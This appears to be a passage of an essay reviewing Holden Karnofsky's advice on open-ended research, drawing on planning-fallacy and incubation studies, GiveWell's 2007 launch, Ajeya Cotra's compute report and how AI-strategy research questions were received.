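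These results support asking someone else, or extrapolating from one's own pace, as ways to correct optimism. They don't show that either gives an accurate date, and Karnofsky's forecast for the 48 websites was badly wrong even though he based it on his actual pace. But he doesn't need much accuracy. Someone who learns that a three-month project is on course to take four years should cut it down even if it would really take two. The tutorial students also had an easier prediction to make than he does. They knew roughly how much work there was and had to predict when they'd get round to it, whereas he usually doesn't know how much work there is.

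### Hubris

The hubris is mostly a way to keep going. Karnofsky recommends that researchers treat the value of their view almost as an axiom once they have developed it a bit. After months of work, they may see how uncertain everything is and imagine readers saying that they knew all this already, or that an expert would know infinitely more. They may then want to do a burst of research to make the piece look more impressive. Karnofsky tells them that they wouldn't have felt the pull to write the piece if what they had was worthless.

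This argument is weak, since people often feel a pull to write worthless things. Believing it may still help a writer finish a draft, provided that somebody else judges the result. Karnofsky also gives better advice, which is to stop looking for support for what you think and explain why you already think it. Sources found afterwards can make a belief look better founded than it is, and a reader who sees the original reasons can judge how good they are.

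Karnofsky also wants researchers to be less ashamed of missing deadlines. In 2007, he and Hassenfeld felt that they absolutely had to launch GiveWell's recommendations by Thanksgiving, 22 November. They planned to cover five causes: saving lives in Africa, global poverty, and early childhood care, education and job opportunities in the United States. As the date approached, they worked through the night and cut huge amounts of planned content, then gave up on all but one cause. They published the page on saving lives in Africa on 6 December, two weeks late, and the one on global poverty not long after. With two of the five causes finished, they hoped to complete the rest in January, but Karnofsky believes they did so in May or so, about four months late. He says they had been working hard but had no idea how much work was left.

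Karnofsky thinks researchers still need deadlines, because without them they would investigate everything in far too much depth and might never finish. He treats an early deadline as a "deadline to have a better deadline". For example, someone who guesses 1 July should hope that by then they will have finished a third of the subquestions, worked out that the rest would take until September, and decided to cut the project down because that is too long. Karnofsky makes these first deadlines "comically aggressive". He might tell himself that he'll start writing tomorrow and be done after 30 hours, even though he knows a first draft is months away. He thinks this speeds him up by making him state his key premises, and he is ready to forgive himself completely when he misses the deadline.

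Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) came close to testing this in *Finishing on time*. In four experiments, they led participants to predict early or late completion times, then recorded when the participants started or finished the task. The predictions affected when people finished tasks done in a single session, but not tasks that needed several. Buehler and colleagues concluded that a prediction helps people get started but matters less and less over a long project. This fits Karnofsky's use of the trick rather well, since he wants to start writing tomorrow, but it gives no reason to think he'll finish any sooner.

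Deadlines that other people set seem to work better. In one of the 1994 studies, students with an external deadline expected to finish in about 6 days but took 11, finishing on average about two days before the work was due. Buehler and colleagues found that the students' finishing times followed the deadlines closely, while their predictions hardly did. GiveWell had set the Thanksgiving deadline itself. A date promised to an editor or a funder might have had more effect, though it wouldn't have reduced the amount of work.

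### Getting stuck

Karnofsky thinks it's often unrealistic to do more than a few hours of solid work a day early in a project. He suggests that someone who has cleared a day for research and played nine hours of video games instead should remember that the last five projects looked much the same and still finished on time. If that's true, it's a good reason to be calm. But the students who thought aloud in the 1994 research rarely mentioned the past, and when they did, they usually picked occasions that justified their optimism. It would be worth writing down how the last five projects went before taking reassurance from them.

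He calls these stretches procrastination or incubation, and there is evidence for incubation. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies of people setting a problem aside and returning to it. Breaks helped by about 0.3 of a standard deviation on average, and by more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand or the task called for many different ideas. A later meta-analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, covers 52 studies of creative tasks and found an average effect of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). The effect was larger when people had seen misleading cues. Looking for a new claim after the old one has failed is similar to these tasks, since the researcher needs fresh ideas and may be stuck on a misleading one.

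However, the benefit comes from stopping after a period of work, so it doesn't justify putting off the start. Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped less when people filled them with mentally demanding tasks, and that for some word problems an undemanding task was better than rest. A difficult video game like Super Meat Boy is therefore probably a poor choice for a break, and washing up might be better.

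### Self-preservation

Karnofsky is "basically totally against" the heroic efforts people are tempted to make when a project is late. GiveWell's launch supports his view, since the founders stayed up all night and still missed the deadline. He says that if Superman's enemy has kryptonite, the most virtuous thing Superman can do is fly away, because he could be useful in many other places. A task sometimes seems frightening because it's a bad idea and needs rethinking.

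His alternative is to make at least a bit of progress on 95% of days and in every week. He calls this jogging and admits it isn't easy. If he means working days, it allows about one completely wasted day a month. He wants to keep a bad day from turning into a bad fortnight, or into an attempt to do a fortnight's work the next day.

This part is aimed especially at effective altruists, who may feel morally obliged to work as much as they possibly can. Karnofsky tells them to work normal hours, expect to be distracted, and take as much holiday as other productive people do. He expects any outsized impact they have to come mostly from their unusual questions and goals, and he thinks of himself as "basically like a hedge fund guy but doing more valuable stuff".

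### Trying a draft on readers

Check-ins are less useful when the colleague shares the author's premises, as Hassenfeld did in 2007. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested testing drafts the way software companies test products. The author writes a version with imperfect arguments and asks a few people from the target audience to read it on a video call with a shared screen. The author then hears their questions and objections as they arise, which are often not the ones an author would guess. Someone replied that this was often a good approach, which the commenter jokingly took as a kind way of saying the suggestion hadn't helped.

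Karnofsky was already doing something similar. In *Seeking beta readers*, he asked for volunteers who had little background in his topics and hadn't discussed them with him. They would get early drafts and have about a week to fill in a feedback form. *Beta Readers are Great* (September 2022) explains why he needed them. Most readers who aren't enjoying a post just click away, and friends may be too kind or too familiar with the ideas. Friends of friends worked for a while, but he had too many posts to keep them interested. He also paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, but most rushed through his "weird topics". The volunteers were much better. He thanks by name 25 who each sent at least three thoughtful reviews, and says the volunteers were often honest about being confused by much of what he wrote.

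A form is easier to use with many readers, and it may be easier to be blunt on a form than to the author's face. Watching someone read shows exactly where they get lost, which they may have forgotten by the time they fill in a form. For a claim as unsettled as the one in 2007, watching two or three people seems better, because they could have asked within minutes what "demonstrated" meant. An AI governance researcher who commented on Karnofsky's advice worried that people who see a rough document may give the wrong kind of feedback. The researcher suggested telling them that it contains hot takes and asking for strong counterarguments, not small corrections.

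### Readers who have used the advice

The evidence for Karnofsky's tips is his own and his teammates' experience, plus the research on planning and incubation, which he doesn't cite. Some readers have also found his advice useful. A reviewer on LessWrong who had spent a lot of time that year trying to get better at research called Karnofsky's post one of the few resources that helped. It described many things the reviewer was already doing, which made them more confident in their decision to continue with AI alignment research full time. Another reader said that Karnofsky's posts on research had been directly applicable to their work, and that *The Wicked Problem Experience*, for example, had validated their approach to an essay on the discovery of laws of nature.

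Both had recognized their own habits in Karnofsky's description and felt better about them. This reassurance matters in work where people often want to give up, but it is different from trying a tip and finding that it works. The graduate student was about to try the outlines and didn't yet know whether they would help. People who write reviews are also more likely than others to have liked the post. Another LessWrong reader had vaguely intended to try learning by writing ever since the post came out. Two years later, the reader still thought it looked good on paper but, "alas", hadn't tried it.

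## AI strategy as a wicked problem, and how the post was received

Six days before *The Wicked Problem Experience* came out, Karnofsky (2022) published *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, which listed 11 questions about AI that he wanted more people to work on. He called most of them vague, open-ended and "generally intimidating". He also promised tips on working on such questions and named *Learning By Writing* as the first instalment, so he presumably wrote the posts about wicked problems partly for future AI researchers.

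The questions are about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least about as much as the industrial revolution did. The first is how hard alignment will be, meaning how hard it will be to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Karnofsky thought a good answer would show funders where to put very large sums. If alignment looks very hard, they could spend heavily on persuading people of this and getting countries and companies to cooperate. If it doesn't, they could help the developers most likely to use transformative AI wisely to be the first to build it. It's difficult to do both, because helping a favoured developer tends to speed up the race to build transformative AI, and a campaign for caution may mostly slow down developers who were already careful.

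Another question is what a realistic best case for the arrival of transformative AI would look like. Karnofsky had the impression that the leading AI labs wanted to do the right thing but had very little to say about what that was. He thought they might quickly endorse a well-worked-out vision if somebody wrote one. A third question is what alignment research result would deserve a $1 billion prize.

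Karnofsky estimated that organisations employed fewer than 20 people in total to work full time on questions like these. He left out people working on their own because he found it harder to know about them. The number is low partly because he defines the work narrowly. Many people had opinions on how hard alignment would be, but he knew of fewer than ten who were trying to produce something that would substantially change readers' minds about it.

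### How hard will alignment be?

In *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, an appendix to the list, Karnofsky gives narrower versions of the alignment question. One is what share of the value of a very good future people should expect to lose because of misaligned AI. Another is how long developers would have to delay transformative AI to bring the chance of a world run by misaligned AI below some level. These are more precise, but a claim that answered either would still be too strong. To defend a figure for the delay, a researcher would need to know what kind of AI developers will build, which safety methods they'll have by then, and how much extra time would improve those methods. The claim that alignment might be hard is too weak, because few people who follow the subject would deny it and no funder would spend money differently after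 reading it.

The intermediate claims Karnofsky suggests are all conditional. One is that catastrophe is very likely if developers only train AI on human feedback and use the best results that five particular lines of safety research could produce. Another is that catastrophe is very unlikely if a certain experiment comes out a certain way. He would write down many claims like these, start arguing for them, drop the ones that were going badly, and keep looking until he had one he could defend.

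Like "out of 59 applicants" in GiveWell's recommendations, the "if" shows readers where the claim stops, so the author doesn't have to investigate everything beyond it. But a conditional claim is too weak when nobody expects the condition to hold. A proof that training on human feedback alone would end in disaster won't worry a company that plans to do much more than that.

Karnofsky also suggests imagining that transformative AI could suddenly be built within a few months, using today's techniques. As in his method of learning by writing, the researcher writes down what they would do to make it safe, guesses the probability of catastrophe if people followed this plan, and asks others why they disagree. He would approach experiments in the same way. It bothers him that he can't describe even a hypothetical result that would convince him an AI system was safe. He would start with an experiment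 that is almost certainly inadequate, such as training a model to please people who check its answers quickly and then seeing whether it also pleases people who check more carefully. Then he would explain in detail what was wrong with the experiment and try again.

### Who should try

Karnofsky thinks that very few people can do this work but that finding out is fairly cheap. He proposes a series of tests:

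| Stage | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagine having a whole free day to work on the question | You have no idea what you would do |
| 2 | Read just enough to start thinking and writing about it | You dread the reading, can't follow it after several tries, or keep reading without getting closer to starting |
| 3 | Take a day to work on it | You do less than two hours of focused work, and a couple more tries go the same way |
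| 4 | Spend most of four weeks on it | You do less than about 60 hours of focused work, or don't feel you're making progress |
| 5 | Spend several months on a rough draft that argues for one useful point | Readers' reactions give some evidence about whether to go on |

He gets the 60 hours by assuming three hours a day, five days a week. He expects most people to drop out in the first three stages, which don't require leaving a job.

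The tests mostly measure whether someone can keep working without much direction. Until the last stage, people judge their own progress and don't have to show anyone their work. If only hours counted, Karnofsky might have passed the fourth stage in 2007 by reading about wells. Someone taking the test would learn more by showing an outline to a critical reader in the first week, as Karnofsky advises in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*.

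He also thinks people rule themselves out too readily for lack of expertise. In 2022 he believed that a very talented and dedicated generalist with no background in computer science could become one of the 25 people with the broadest knowledge of AI alignment within a year. One commenter disagreed, arguing that alignment research is of little use to anyone who doesn't also understand how AI systems are developed, which takes much longer to learn. Another pointed out that advice on AI governance often recommends working in government or at a leading AI lab first. Karnofsky replied that people could test their fit without much experience, but that some experience would help them do the work, with diminishing returns beyond that. This seems right, since the early stages mainly test persistence.

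Carrick Flynn had described much the same shortage more than four years earlier, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn recruited staff for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and coined the term "disentanglement research" for work on questions whose basic concepts and methods nobody has settled. He had tried it and failed. He could recognise good work, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, but had no idea how people did it. His best advice was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". He knew no good way to tell who could do it except by looking at who already had, but he encouraged people who weren't sure to pick a question and try.

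Karnofsky's posts are more useful than this to someone starting out, because they describe what to do day to day. But neither he nor Flynn has much evidence on whether his steps make people better at the work. Their accounts also aren't fully independent, since Karnofsky commented on drafts of Flynn's post.

Flynn concluded that most work on AI policy would have to wait until somebody had untangled the strategic questions. He advised most people, even extremely talented ones, to build up their skills and get into positions of influence in the meantime. Some of his reviewers doubted that this untangling was so central. Flynn thought he and the reviewers disagreed about how many well-defined questions were already available and how much answering them would help. He has since marked the post as no longer endorsed.

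Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, agreed that the questions were entangled but thought the advice to wait might be dangerous. People who ignored it would go ahead without guidance or proper peer review, and a bad early policy can be very hard to reverse. A commenter on Flynn's post similarly objected that AI strategy was "replete with wicked problems", so researchers would never be very confident in their recommendations, and if they stayed silent, less careful people would gain influence.

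Gruetzemacher uses "wicked" in Rittel and Webber's sense. He argues that AI is also a super wicked problem, a term from research on climate change for wicked problems with four further features: time is running out, no central authority is in charge, the people trying to end the problem also contribute to it, and everyone favours short-term benefits. For example, people who worry about advanced AI still buy products whose profits pay for more of it. These difficulties face a whole society, whereas Karnofsky mostly describes the difficulties of one person writing a draft. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends dialogue mapping, a technique for helping groups with different aims reach a shared understanding of a problem. His paper is a short preliminary analysis and gives no evidence that this would work for AI.

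Gruetzemacher and Karnofsky agree more about how much effort to spend. Gruetzemacher uses the systems theorist Russell Ackoff's distinction between solving a problem (finding the best answer), resolving it (finding one that is good enough) and dissolving it (changing the situation so that the choice no longer matters). He advises researchers to save resources by resolving problems when a good-enough answer will do, which is close to the laziness Karnofsky recommends. GiveWell dissolved a problem, in Ackoff's sense, when it published a claim that didn't depend on the 48 websites.

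Gruetzemacher ends by reminding readers that the planner has no right to be wrong. This applied to very little of Karnofsky's earlier research, but it applies to what funders might do with answers to the AI questions. Nobody can undo two years of AI development after paying to speed it up. He says he wouldn't want to start spending billions on an outcome before all the good arguments against it had been properly considered. Even the prize could do harm by drawing researchers away from their existing work, possibly towards the wrong goal. A conclusion that a critic could overturn in ten hours is a poor basis for decisions like these, though it may be good enough for a blog post.

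### Knowing when a report is finished

Karnofsky contrasts working directly on the big questions with research in "bite-sized chunks", such as a historical case study or a paper clarifying some terms. He thinks the smaller projects are reasonable, especially as practice. But in his view, a researcher who works directly on the main question gets better at skipping whatever doesn't bear on it, and others can see from an imperfect answer what to work on next. His example is Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI will arrive, which estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system. Others have since written reports on several of its weak points.

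In a January 2021 interview, Cotra described writing it. The interview appears in *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* (2025), a podcast collection from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Academic fields teach newcomers how big a result has to be to publish, but Cotra had no such standard, and there was nearly always more research to do than she had expected. She had an internal draft in November 2019. In January 2020 she began the version for publication and gave herself until 9 March, then spent about six weeks worrying about how to frame it.

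A flaw in the question held her up. She had been asking how much computation it takes to train transformative AI, but the answer changes from year to year as algorithms improve. She ended up asking how much it would take if somebody had to do it today. This is a successful example of hypothesis rearticulation, and she thinks the report is stronger for it. At other times, she says, a writer should just admit that a notion is fuzzy and carry on, and it's very hard to tell which situation you're in. She also doesn't regret most of the extra research that made the project so much longer than planned, though someone following Karnofsky's advice to forecast when they'll finish and cut work accordingly might have dropped some of it.

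Cotra also noticed herself doing what she calls defensive writing. She knew that machine learning experts would read the report, so she wrote ten reasonable pages on machine learning theory that had little to do with her main point. The most important part, how much computation training would take, was also the hardest to defend. She kept wanting to work on hardware forecasts instead, because there she could say things that "didn't sound stupid". This is a more specific version of the temptation Karnofsky warns about, which is to do a late burst of research to make a piece look impressive. A writer could check for this by comparing each part's length with how much the conclusion depends on it.

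Cotra felt less pressure once she decided that her job was to lay out the arguments and build a clear model into which other people could put their own numbers, rather than to get the right number herself. This more modest goal helped because she could achieve it. But Karnofsky admired the report for proposing an answer to the question that he and his colleagues cared about most, and a funder with money to spend still has to pick a number, so her approach left some of the difficulty to her readers.

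Cotra's account isn't independent support for Karnofsky's, since he was the main reader of her early drafts and took some of his tips from her. A researcher who responded to the interview provides a better comparison. This researcher missed a lot of deadlines on projects for the effective altruism movement, which kept producing spin-offs that had spin-offs of their own. Their psychology research as an honours student had kept to its original design and finished on schedule. They called this weak evidence, and a student project is also small and supervised. But the same person did both kinds of work, which suggests that much of the trouble comes from lacking an established field.

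### What has changed since 2022

Few people seem to have taken up the questions at first. In August 2022, six months after the list came out, a grantmaker considering funding such attempts commented that they had met many people who supported others trying but few who were putting in substantial effort themselves.

One reader, Evan Murphy, did try. He chose the question of which well-defined research projects would be most useful for alignment, and before starting he narrowed it to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He knew he wouldn't be able to say whether interpretability was better than the alternatives, but hoped somebody else could use his work to compare them. Karnofsky recommends this sort of narrowing. Murphy said in March that he hoped to have something to show in a few or several weeks, and published the first two posts in May.

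Some people who used to work on the big questions now have more clearly defined jobs. Cotra works on risk assessment at METR, according to *It's Crunch Time*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast that reissues a later interview with her. Karnofsky works on Anthropic's safety commitments. A researcher writing a risk assessment or a company policy has a document to produce and people waiting for it, so there may be more well-defined work than there was in 2022. But two careers are weak evidence, and deciding how much risk is acceptable still involves many of the old questions.

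Rob Wiblin, who hosted that interview, says in his summary that every major AI company has the same safety plan, which is to use powerful AI to work out how to make AI safe. Karnofsky suggested a very similar plan as a writing exercise in his appendix, where he imagined training an AI to do safety research or advise people on strategy, after testing it in restricted settings. In 2022 a researcher had to invent a plan before criticising it, but now the companies have one. Criticising it is a narrower task than asking how hard alignment will be, though it still has no agreed end point.

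AI could also do some of this research. AI systems seem to do better on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones, which are harder to judge. Karnofsky's questions are open-ended, but many of the tasks involved in answering them aren't. An AI agent could probably have gone through the 48 charity websites in an afternoon, but Karnofsky would still have had to decide what counted as good evidence and whether the claim was worth making.

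### Reception

*The Wicked Problem Experience* had 125 points on LessWrong by 2025, and the site's curators featured it. One curator thought that much of the world's work comes from looking where it is easiest to look, or from replacing a hard question with an easier one. The curator said they featured the post because it was great to see somebody point out that the real problems are often different and describe what it's like to tackle them.

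Another LessWrong reader, interested in the wells, suggested ignoring the charity's reasoning and asking how wells save lives, whether people had clean water before, and whether disasters affect the supply. These are sensible questions, and they show how easily a reader can start on the detour that took Karnofsky three weeks.

The post did less well on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum's page about Karnofsky lists it with 72 points, compared with 115 for *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* and 298 for the list of AI questions. One commenter planned to send the post to aspiring researchers who asked what it was like to work at an effective altruist think tank, because it matched their experience of many projects that ended in an article. They added that projects ending in a decision, such as which charity to start, were a bit different. This fits Karnofsky's story, because someone making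 a decision can stop when more research is unlikely to change it, while a writer can always address another objection.

LessWrong also holds an annual review in which users vote on older posts. In the 2022 review, *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* came 37th, *Learning By Writing* came 45th, and *The Wicked Problem Experience* came 63rd. (*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* numbers the posts from zero, so its numbers are one lower than these ranks.) The site gave special treatment to the top 50, which included the first two. LessWrong users had published 5,330 posts that year, but only 168 reached the final vote. To qualify, a post needed votes from at least two people and at least one written review. *The Wicked Problem Experience* had exactly one review, so it might not have reached the final vote without it.

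These figures show that the posts found an audience on two websites whose users do a lot of this kind of writing, and that voters in the review preferred the advice to the story, but not whether the advice works. Featuring a post also brings it more readers who can vote for it. The list of AI questions has about four times as many points on the Effective Altruism Forum as *The Wicked Problem Experience*, yet the grantmaker who looked for people working on those questions found many supporters but few researchers.
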